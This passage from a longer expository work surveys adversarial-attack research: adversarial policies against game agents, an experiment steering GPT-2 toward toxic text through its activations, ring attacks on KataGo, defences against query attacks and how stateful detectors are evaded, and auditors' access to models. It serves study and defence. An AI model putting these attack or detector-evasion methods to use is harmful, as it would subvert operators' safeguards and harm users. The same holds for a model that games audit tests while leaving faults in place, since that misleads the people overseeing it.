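The experiment that let attackers see GPT-2's activations comes from research on agents, programs that choose one action after another, such as moves in a game. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that gradient attacks that alter what an agent observes work about as well as they do on image classifiers. But an opponent in a game usually can't edit the agent's observations. It can only affect them through its own actions, as a footballer does by running and kicking.

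Knowing the target's weights helps an attacker less in a game than against an image classifier. The outcome depends on the game's rules or physics as well as on the target's network, so the attacker usually can't compute a gradient from the final score back to its own moves and has to learn by trial and error.

A hypothetical penalty shoot-out shows how seeing a target's internal state could help an attacker. Suppose a goalkeeper program faces 1,000 different run-ups, and its network turns each one into a single number. The keeper dives one way if the number is positive and the other way if it is negative. An attacker who sees only the dives needs one kick from each run-up, 1,000 in total, to learn where the keeper goes. An attacker who also sees the number before shooting needs only one kick, to learn which way the keeper dives when the number is positive. After 1,000 kicks both attackers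 score every time, so seeing the internal state has only made learning faster. But if the first attacker's memory is too small to store 1,000 separate answers, it never catches up, and seeing the internal state also gives the second attacker a higher final level.

Neither attacker would discover that a run-up of thirty specific steps makes the keeper walk out of the goal, because that weakness, like the password backdoor, would be visible only in the weights.

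### Training an agent to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent. Because the opponent doesn't learn during training, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. After each action, the attacker doesn't need to know which changes came from the opponent and which from the physics. Training rewards wins, penalises losses and draws, and makes the actions that led to wins more likely.

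In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers to beat simulated robots without access to the robots' weights or activations. Other researchers had trained the robots for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against older copies of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

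In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86% of the time. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the attack works, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, in effect blinding the runner to it. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The attack therefore works through what the runner observes. Strange behaviour alone isn't enough, since blockers that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

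The method was less successful in other games. In sumo, where an attacker that falls over loses, it won 62% and 45% of games against two of the three humanoid targets, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, whose joint positions give the attacker fewer numbers to manipulate in the target's observations.

Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

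### Reading the other player's network

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested whether an adversarial policy does better if it can observe its target's internal state. They used a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players and picks one of 19 actions at each step. An agent gained a point for scoring, lost one for conceding, and gained 0.1 for every tenth of the pitch it advanced the ball.

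They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, half of them against a simple rule-based program and half against another trained agent. They then trained four types of attacker against each target, also for 50 million steps. All four saw the pitch. At each step, three of them also received numbers that the target's network had just computed from the same situation:

| Attacker | What it saw inside the target | p-value against the blind attacker |
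|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | |
| Action and value | The probability of each action, and the target's estimate of how well it would do | 0.006 |
| Activations | The final layer, from which the network computes both of those | 0.00001 |
| Everything | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The two attackers that saw the activations did best. They did as well after 5 million steps as the blind attacker did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if seeing the internals made no difference.

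The experiment is strong evidence that seeing the target's activations helps an attacker learn faster. The activations contain no information about the match that the blind attacker lacked, because the target computes them from the same view of the pitch, but they save the attacker from having to learn what the target computes. The evidence that seeing them also makes the attacker better in the end is weaker. Attackers that saw the activations were better after the same amount of training, but the experiment stopped at 50 million steps, so the blind attackers might have caught up later.

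The advantage may also have had little to do with the particular target. A trained player's activations summarise what matters in a football match, so they could help any beginner learn the game. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the target fail as adversarial, which would include an attacker that had simply become a better footballer. They did not test an attacker that received the activations of a different trained player, and that comparison would have shown whether the advantage depended on this target. The attacker that saw the action probabilities had the most direct information about what the target was about to do, but it gained the least of the three. This is slight evidence that the activations helped with football in general, although they also determine the action probabilities.

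The experiment couldn't test whether internals reveal weaknesses that feedback would miss, because the attackers never saw the weights and saw activations only in situations they had reached by playing.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Casper and colleagues also trained attackers to make GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, produce toxic text. Each attempt was a single step:

1. GPT-2 writes ten tokens without interference.
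2. A separate text encoder turns those tokens into 768 numbers, which the attacker receives.
3. The attacker chooses changes to GPT-2's activations at the fourth layer for those ten tokens.
4. GPT-2 writes 15 more tokens, and a classifier scores how toxic they are. The score is the attacker's reward.

Nine attackers received only the encoder's output. Another nine also received GPT-2's fourth-layer activations for the last token. Casper and colleagues call the first group black-box, but both groups could change the target's internals directly. The groups differed only in what they could see before making the change.

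The attackers that saw the activations learned faster and were clearly ahead after 90,000 steps (p = 0.002), but the two groups were about equal at the end, after 150,000 steps. Casper and colleagues describe the gain as modest. One reason may be that the encoder already gave the blind attackers a good summary of the text from which GPT-2 computes its activations.

In a third experiment, they trained a simulated running robot against both kinds of attacker to make it more robust. Training against attackers that could see the robot's internal state brought no clear improvement over training against those that couldn't.

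### Beating superhuman Go programs without their weights

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a freely available Go program whose network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move it also explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is called its visits. With more than 128 visits per move, the 2022 version plays better than any person.

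Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial policies against it. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. In the terms used here this is feedback, although it is much richer than what the robot attackers had, because the attacker could check how KataGo would reply to moves that neither side had played yet. It did this while searching for its own next move:

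1. Start from the current board and follow one possible continuation.
2. On the attacker's turns, choose a move that the attacker's own network and the search so far both favour.
3. On KataGo's turns, run KataGo's network on the position and draw a move from the probabilities it returns.
4. At a position the search hasn't reached before, have the attacker's network estimate its chance of winning, and use the estimate to update the moves that led there.
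5. After 600 visits, play one of the moves that the search explored most.

The attacker's network started from random weights and needs about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against the strongest version with more and more search. Wang and colleagues argue that starting from random weights helps the attacker explore, while an attacker that started as a copy of the target might just become a stronger Go player.

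The first attacker to succeed tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker lost every game against the modified program.

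They then repeated the training against the modified program and got a much stronger attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The unmodified KataGo lost 97% of games to this attacker when searching with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% with 10 million. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because KataGo's search made each game take a lot of computation.

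The attacker is a poor Go player. It ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and it lost to one of the researchers, a novice. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings of stones.

### Predicting moves and reading the network

The attacker's search treated KataGo as a player that doesn't search, so its predictions were wrong whenever search changed KataGo's move. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This version predicts KataGo's moves much better, but it multiplies the computation needed for the attacker's search by KataGo's number of visits.

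Full prediction helped most where the attack was weak with low-compute prediction. The passing trick had been trained only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15% of games with low-compute prediction and 88% with full prediction. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with full prediction. The ring attack already did so well against KataGo with up to 128 visits that full prediction couldn't improve on it.

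The ring attacker had more room to improve against KataGo with a million visits, where it lost 9 of 50 games. In 5 of the 9, a Go expert found that the attacker had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with a limited simulation of KataGo's search. The attacker found the right move in two of them with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000.

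These gains come from a better model of what the target will do, and an attacker can get one by running the target, without knowing how its network works. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that does need the weights. It would retrain a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves against the attacker, and would need no more computation during play than the less computationally demanding version. They leave it for later work, so none of the attackers they tested uses the internals. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the attacker already won 97% of games, so using the weights could hardly have raised the win rate, though it might have reduced the computation needed for training.

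### Carrying the attack to other programs

Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally never beat either program.

The attack transferred much better when a person used it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, a KataGo-based bot with no connection to the research. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used ring attacks against several more top programs.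 Once someone has found and understood a weakness, people can use it against targets they have never studied.

### Repaired programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win a game against KataGo when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against repaired versions of KataGo, and it started winning again.

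Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, again without giving the attackers any weights. They attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and repairing the program for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

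| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
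| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer program | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training its target. The other attacks in the table all use rings, whose differences in shape and surroundings barely matter to a human player.

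The repairs made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-times-repaired program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues still always found a successful attack, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the target. The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits without any training against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the vulnerability, and suspect that it comes from training a program mainly against itself.

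### Explaining a weakness after finding it

In the Go experiments, an attacker that could only run KataGo's network found a weakness in how it judges rings. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. The results therefore don't show that an attacker needs access to a network's internals to discover a hidden weakness.

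Wang and colleagues had KataGo's weights, and they looked inside the network after the attack had succeeded. They changed a stone or two to break the ring in positions that contained one, without affecting who was winning or what the best next move was. A few groups of activations in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to whether the ring was complete. When they gave the same ring position to KataGo from before and after its repair, these groups differed most between the two versions. But they already knew from the attack which positions to compare. They suggest looking for the cause in these activations, and perhaps repairing it there, but caution that the mistake may begin earlier in the network.

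## Does hiding a model or limiting its answers protect it?

The attackers that beat KataGo never used its weights, so hiding the weights would not have protected it as long as others could run the program. Companies that sell access to a classifier over the internet usually keep the weights private. They can also alter the scores they return, limit or monitor each customer's queries, and keep their defenses secret. Each measure hinders only some attackers, and most also have drawbacks for honest users.

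### Hiding the weights

An attacker without the weights can't run PGD on the target itself. In the RobustBlack tests, transfer attacks did nearly as well as white-box ones against an ordinary classifier, but against an adversarially trained one, the best black-box attack did little more than a third of the white-box damage. Hiding the weights therefore helps most when the model is already fairly robust. Attackers can sometimes recover hidden weights by extraction, but so far only from networks much smaller than commercial ones.

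### Altering the scores

If a service returns only labels, the attacker has to use a label-only attack, which typically takes thousands of queries instead of dozens. But many customers need scores, for example to pass doubtful cases to a person. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that are still useful to customers but mislead attackers.

The simplest way to limit a model's answers is to round the percentages it reports. The toy classifier gives its cat picture a score of 2, which converts to 88.08%. If the service reports whole percentages, an attacker who tests one pixel at a time sees 88% every time. An attacker who changes a block of 200 pixels whose weights share a sign moves the score by 0.06, which changes the reported figure to 87% or 89%. Square Attack starts with squares of thousands of pixels, so rounding probably hinders it less than it hinders attacks that measure small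 slopes.

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all the raw scores by a new random number for each query before converting them to probabilities. If that number ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 for the toy classifier, the service reports between 73% and 95% for the cat picture. It always answers "cat", because multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign of the score. The attacker can calculate the multiplied score from the probability, but that score varies by about 0.6 between queries, far more than the 0.0003 change from altering one pixel.

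An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers. The attacker would have to send both the original and the altered picture about 7.4 million times before the remaining noise was as small as the effect of one pixel. About 740 times would be enough for a block of 100 pixels whose weights share a sign, so knowing in advance which pixels to group reduces the repetitions by a factor of ten thousand. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that its defence improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80% and made attacks that average over the noise need considerably more queries. It also acknowledges that the defence does nothing against label-only attacks.

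Some defenders add the noise to the picture instead. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) tested six query attacks with up to 20,000 queries. The attacks' average success rate fell from 87.9% to 10.0%, and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Input noise also hinders label-only attackers, who work close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label. Honest users whose pictures lie near the boundary can get wrong answers for the same reason. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) notes that large noise may lower accuracy. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that changing only the scores leaves every prediction unchanged.

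Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that random noise can't stop a determined attacker, who can average it out or send more queries. For each query, their defence uses the classifier's own gradients to change the output probabilities slightly, keeping the same top label. It chooses the change, within a fixed limit, so that the gradient an attacker measures points as far as possible from the true one. Averaging doesn't help, because the same picture always gets the same answer.

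Javeri and colleagues report that their defence protects better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy. It does distort the probabilities that customers receive. AAA, an earlier defence of this type, also gave consistent but misleading scores, and *Random Logit Scaling* describes an attack designed against AAA that raised success rates by more than 35%. Javeri and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who adapt to it, but others have had little time to attack it since it was published in October 2026.

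Defences that change only the scores have the same limit, because they don't move the decision boundary. Every adversarial example that existed before still works, and an attacker who made one on a surrogate can use it without seeing the scores.

### Limiting and watching the queries

A query limit hinders extraction most, because extraction can take millions of queries. It also hinders label-only attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Inception-v4, HopSkipJump still needed a clearly visible change after 2,000 queries. A limit at that point would hinder an attacker with two surrogates less, since that attacker needed a change less than a quarter as large. Score-based attacks on ordinary classifiers often take only a few dozen queries, so they may finish before any practical limit applies.

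Attackers can get around a limit per customer by opening several accounts, so some services may prefer to look for the attack itself. Query attacks send long series of nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for such series and tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns only labels:

1. A small network converts each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives similar-looking pictures similar lists.
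2. The service stores the lists separately for each account.
3. For each new picture, the service finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the account as an attacker's and closes it.

Chen and colleagues let the attacker open a new account after each alarm. Both attacks they tried then succeeded every time, but the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and a label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. A single adversarial example would therefore take hundreds or thousands of accounts, each of which might require a new phone number or credit card.

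Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a false alarm. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 varied pictures could expect about ten false alarms, any of which might get the account closed. They say a real service may need a lower rate.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across accounts. It converts each picture into a small set of codes, computed so that near copies share most of them. It detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded, while 78% to 100% succeeded against Chen and colleagues' detector. Researchers have since evaded Blacklight and other detectors that look for similar queries.

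Blacklight also flags honest customers. For example, a security camera's long runs of almost identical pictures resemble an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to follow a trend. Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in the scores of camera stills. They mixed the first 50 queries of attacks with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives the results on ImageNet, averaged over five attacks.

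| Detector | Attack queries caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate both as the share of benign queries that set off an alarm and as the share of alarms that were false, so the 42% rate could mean either. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but let almost half of the attack queries through.

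One detector that looks for attacks in the queries a model receives took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, which may be too late to stop a fast score-based attack on an easy picture. Chen and colleagues point out that no detector of this kind can catch a transfer attack, because the attacker sends only the finished picture.

### Keeping the defence secret

Transfer attacks can work even when a defender hides the model's weights, alters its scores and limits queries. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked if a defender could hinder these attacks by also hiding whether the target has a defence, such as adversarial training. They ran nine attacks, using 18 models as surrogates and 163 others as targets. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.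 The table shows the average increase in the targets' error rates, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one in the middle of the robustness ranking.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets, CIFAR-10 | Defended targets, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary targets, ImageNet | Defended targets, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attackers did better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates of varying robustness and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transferred from it. Knowing only that the target is defended therefore helps an attacker a good deal.

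Most earlier evaluations used only ordinary surrogates, which makes defended models look safer than they are. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack using an ordinary surrogate added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate, while the best using a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet the ratio was 2.15.

To measure what secrecy is worth, Fenaux and colleagues treat the attack as a game with two players. The defender chooses an ordinary or a defended target, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be high and the defender wants it to be low. These are the error rates for the attack VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, including mistakes the targets make without an attack:

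| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the open version of the game, known as a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. If the defender picks an ordinary target, the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate and gets 58.16%. If the defender picks a defended target, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. The defender therefore does best by picking the defended target.

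In the secret version, a Nash game, both players choose without seeing the other's choice, and the defender can gain by being unpredictable. Suppose the defender uses an ordinary target 21.53% of the time. An attacker with an ordinary surrogate then gets

$$0.2153 \times 58.16\% + 0.7847 \times 30.01\% \approx 36.07\%$$

and an attacker with a defended surrogate gets the same. The attacker has no way to do better, and the error rate is 0.34 points lower than in the open game. Fenaux and colleagues take this difference as the cost of revealing the defence.

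Keeping the defense secret reduced the attacker's success in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the reduction was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These reductions are small because an attacker who doesn't know whether the model is defended can guess that a sensible defender will usually defend it. Secrecy mainly protects against attackers who wrongly expect an ordinary target, and they lose much more. On defended CIFAR-10 targets, VNI-FGSM produced an error rate of 15.68% with an ordinary surrogate and 29.47% with a defended one.

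Some of the loss also comes from a rule of the open game, which makes the defender commit to one kind of target. A defender could instead publish the odds and choose at random for each query. Knowing the odds would not help the attacker, because neither surrogate can achieve an error rate above 36.07% against them. But using an ordinary model for a fifth of the queries would be unwise in practice. The game includes only transfer attacks, and an attacker with query access could fool the ordinary model far more easily. Having a defence matters much more than hiding it. Against an attacker with the matching surrogate, a defence lowers the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41% on ImageNet, and from 85.55% to 29.47% on CIFAR-10.

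### How real attackers work

The attackers in this comparison so far have all been researchers with good algorithms. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and staff had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

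In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts leave out the time people spend thinking, however, and the third-placed team may have spent less of it, since it submitted first and the winning team submitted last.

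Real systems also surround a model with other defences. The first layers of Facebook's spam filter try to block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few cases reach the deep-learning layer. The filter combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets much poorer feedback than attackers do in most experiments.

This evidence has gaps, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim. An incident database contains only the attacks someone noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would miss a page an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently called it harmless. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the conclusion for network intrusion detectors, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues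 for it. It does add that outsiders normally have neither the gradients of such a system nor any way to query it, which is a reason to expect the conclusion to hold. In one test, Li's random changes to traffic data worked about three quarters as often as computed ones, which also suggests that an intruder may gain little from a more careful attack.

If most real attackers rely on guesswork and knowledge of the task, hiding a model's weights or altering its scores takes away only information they weren't using.

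### What secrecy costs examiners

A company that keeps a model from attackers usually keeps it from outside auditors too. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. They distinguish white-box access, in which they include the ability to train the model further, from "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

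They argue in part that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. The password backdoor described earlier is an extreme case. A developer who knows the auditor's tests could also correct the model's answers to those tests and leave the underlying fault in place.

Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot may find no examples of this. An auditor who can see its activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot can't be adapting to the difference. This is stronger evidence than a list of harmless answers, but only if the auditor's classifier was good enough to detect the information.

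Auditors with the weights can also change the activations directly, which can be done in small steps, unlike changing text. If the model behaves well under these changes, they can be more confident that no input will make it misbehave. They can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. This matters if the weights might leak, or if the developer lets customers train the model further.

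The argument that white-box attacks are stronger is less convincing for language models. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive there, and that some of the most effective attacks involve people writing or guiding the text. A later comparison by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues supports this. But Casper and colleagues argue that gradient methods find a different kind of failure, such as strings of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to try. Similarly, an auditor who had to rely on other models' gradients would probably have missed Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures.

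An auditor who has the weights can still use every black-box method, so the concession doesn't mean that auditors are as well off without them. The dispute is over whether the extra findings justify the cost and the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. They support their own case with other researchers' results, and they don't compare what the same auditors find with and without the weights.

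An auditor with only a customer's access also runs into the defences meant for attackers. Testing how a classifier responds to small changes takes many nearly identical queries, which a detector like Blacklight may flag. If the service alters its scores, the classifier may look more robust than it is, much as a network with masked gradients does. The auditor would at least need to know about these defences, and preferably have them switched off.

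Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access to a model without giving them a copy. The developer could let them run white-box tests remotely on its own servers, or invite them to work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Remote access is the hardest to get right because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some white-box test results, such as the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues expect developers and auditors to disagree about particular requests, and propose a process for settling these disputes.

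## Can people be exploited without a model of their minds?

Nobody can copy a person's brain or compute a gradient through it, so every attack on a person is a black-box attack. The attacker can still develop the attack on a surrogate model, learn from the person's responses, or rely on general facts about people. Researchers have tried all three, sometimes without anything a psychologist would call a model of the mind.

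### Pictures made to fool networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether transfer attacks also work on human viewers. They made each adversarial picture on ten convolutional networks at once. In front of each network they put a layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each of the 38 viewers then completed between 140 and 950 trials:

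1. The viewer looks at a cross in the middle of the screen.
2. A picture appears for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that interrupt the viewer's processing of it.
3. The viewer has a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

The perturbation budget was ε = 32 brightness levels out of 255, twice the usual limit for transfer attacks. Viewers could see the changes, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original animal.

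A drop in accuracy could mean only that the changes had damaged the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures with the change alone flipped upside down, so that it added as much noise but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks they had kept out of the attack, the flipped changes altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers, while the original changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Human viewers were also less accurate with the original changes than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pictures of cats and dogs and of two vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

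In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. Viewers might see a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the attack had only damaged the picture, they would have chosen "dog" half the time, but in all three groups of pictures they chose the class the attack aimed at significantly more often than that.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the adversarial changes raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control in what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers then removed the time limit and cut ε to between 2 and 16. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same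 object, so the object couldn't decide the choice. The table shows how far participants' agreement with the networks exceeded 50%, averaged over the four values of ε.

| The two versions | Participants | Agreement above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat pushed towards "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
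| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness. In the first, the attack may just have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. In the second, participants might have picked whichever version looked more distorted, though a separate check suggested that they didn't. The third rules out both explanations, because participants chose differently from the same pair depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. But its questions are odd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

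The attack affects people much less than it affects networks. With ε = 2 in the third design, people's choices agreed with the attack 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures agreed 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute some of the gap to inattention, and more of it to differences between brains and these networks, such as people learning from a richer world than a set of photographs and the visual cortex having many feedback connections.

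*Humans can decipher adversarial images* made a stronger claim about the resemblance, reporting that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of adversarial picture, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. It found that agreement was weak and fell to near chance after controls for the choice of pictures and answer options, and it suggests that participants guessed from features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants also had to choose between two answers, so their results don't show that anyone saw a cat in an omelette. When people had to classify single altered pictures, they made few errors even at ε = 16.

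The surrogates in these experiments were photograph classifiers, and the only facts about people that Elsayed and colleagues added were about the eye. Veerabadran and colleagues found that pictures made on a convolutional network and on a transformer both shifted people's choices, to 51.5% and 52.5%. When participants compared the two directly, they preferred the transformer's pictures by a wide margin, although a transformer's structure is less like that of the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This is close to the shared-patterns explanation of why attacks transfer between networks.

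### An adversary trained on recorded choices

An attacker can influence people's decisions by training a surrogate model on their behavior. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state after every event, to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to manipulate the first, and tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

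In one game, the player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees a smiley or a sad face after each choice. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decides which squares will give a reward if chosen. It aims to make the player prefer one square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the surrogate on 484 people who had played without an adversary. When 157 new participants played against the adversary, they chose its target square 70% of the time.

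The adversary did this by placing rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Suppose a player always returns to the adversary's square after an unrewarded try of the other. The adversary leaves the try unrewarded and puts a reward on the other square for the next turn. After 25 such tries, it has used up the quota, and the player has never seen any of those rewards.

The surrogate had to resemble people for this to work. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each choice brings. That adversary steered Q-learners to its square 73% of the time, but it steered the surrogate trained on people only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on the human surrogate steered that surrogate 76% of the time and Q-learners 55%. At least in simulation, using data on how people choose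 instead of a general theory of learning therefore raised the success rate against the human surrogate by about 18 percentage points.

Their adversaries for two other games differed in how much they learned about the person they were playing:

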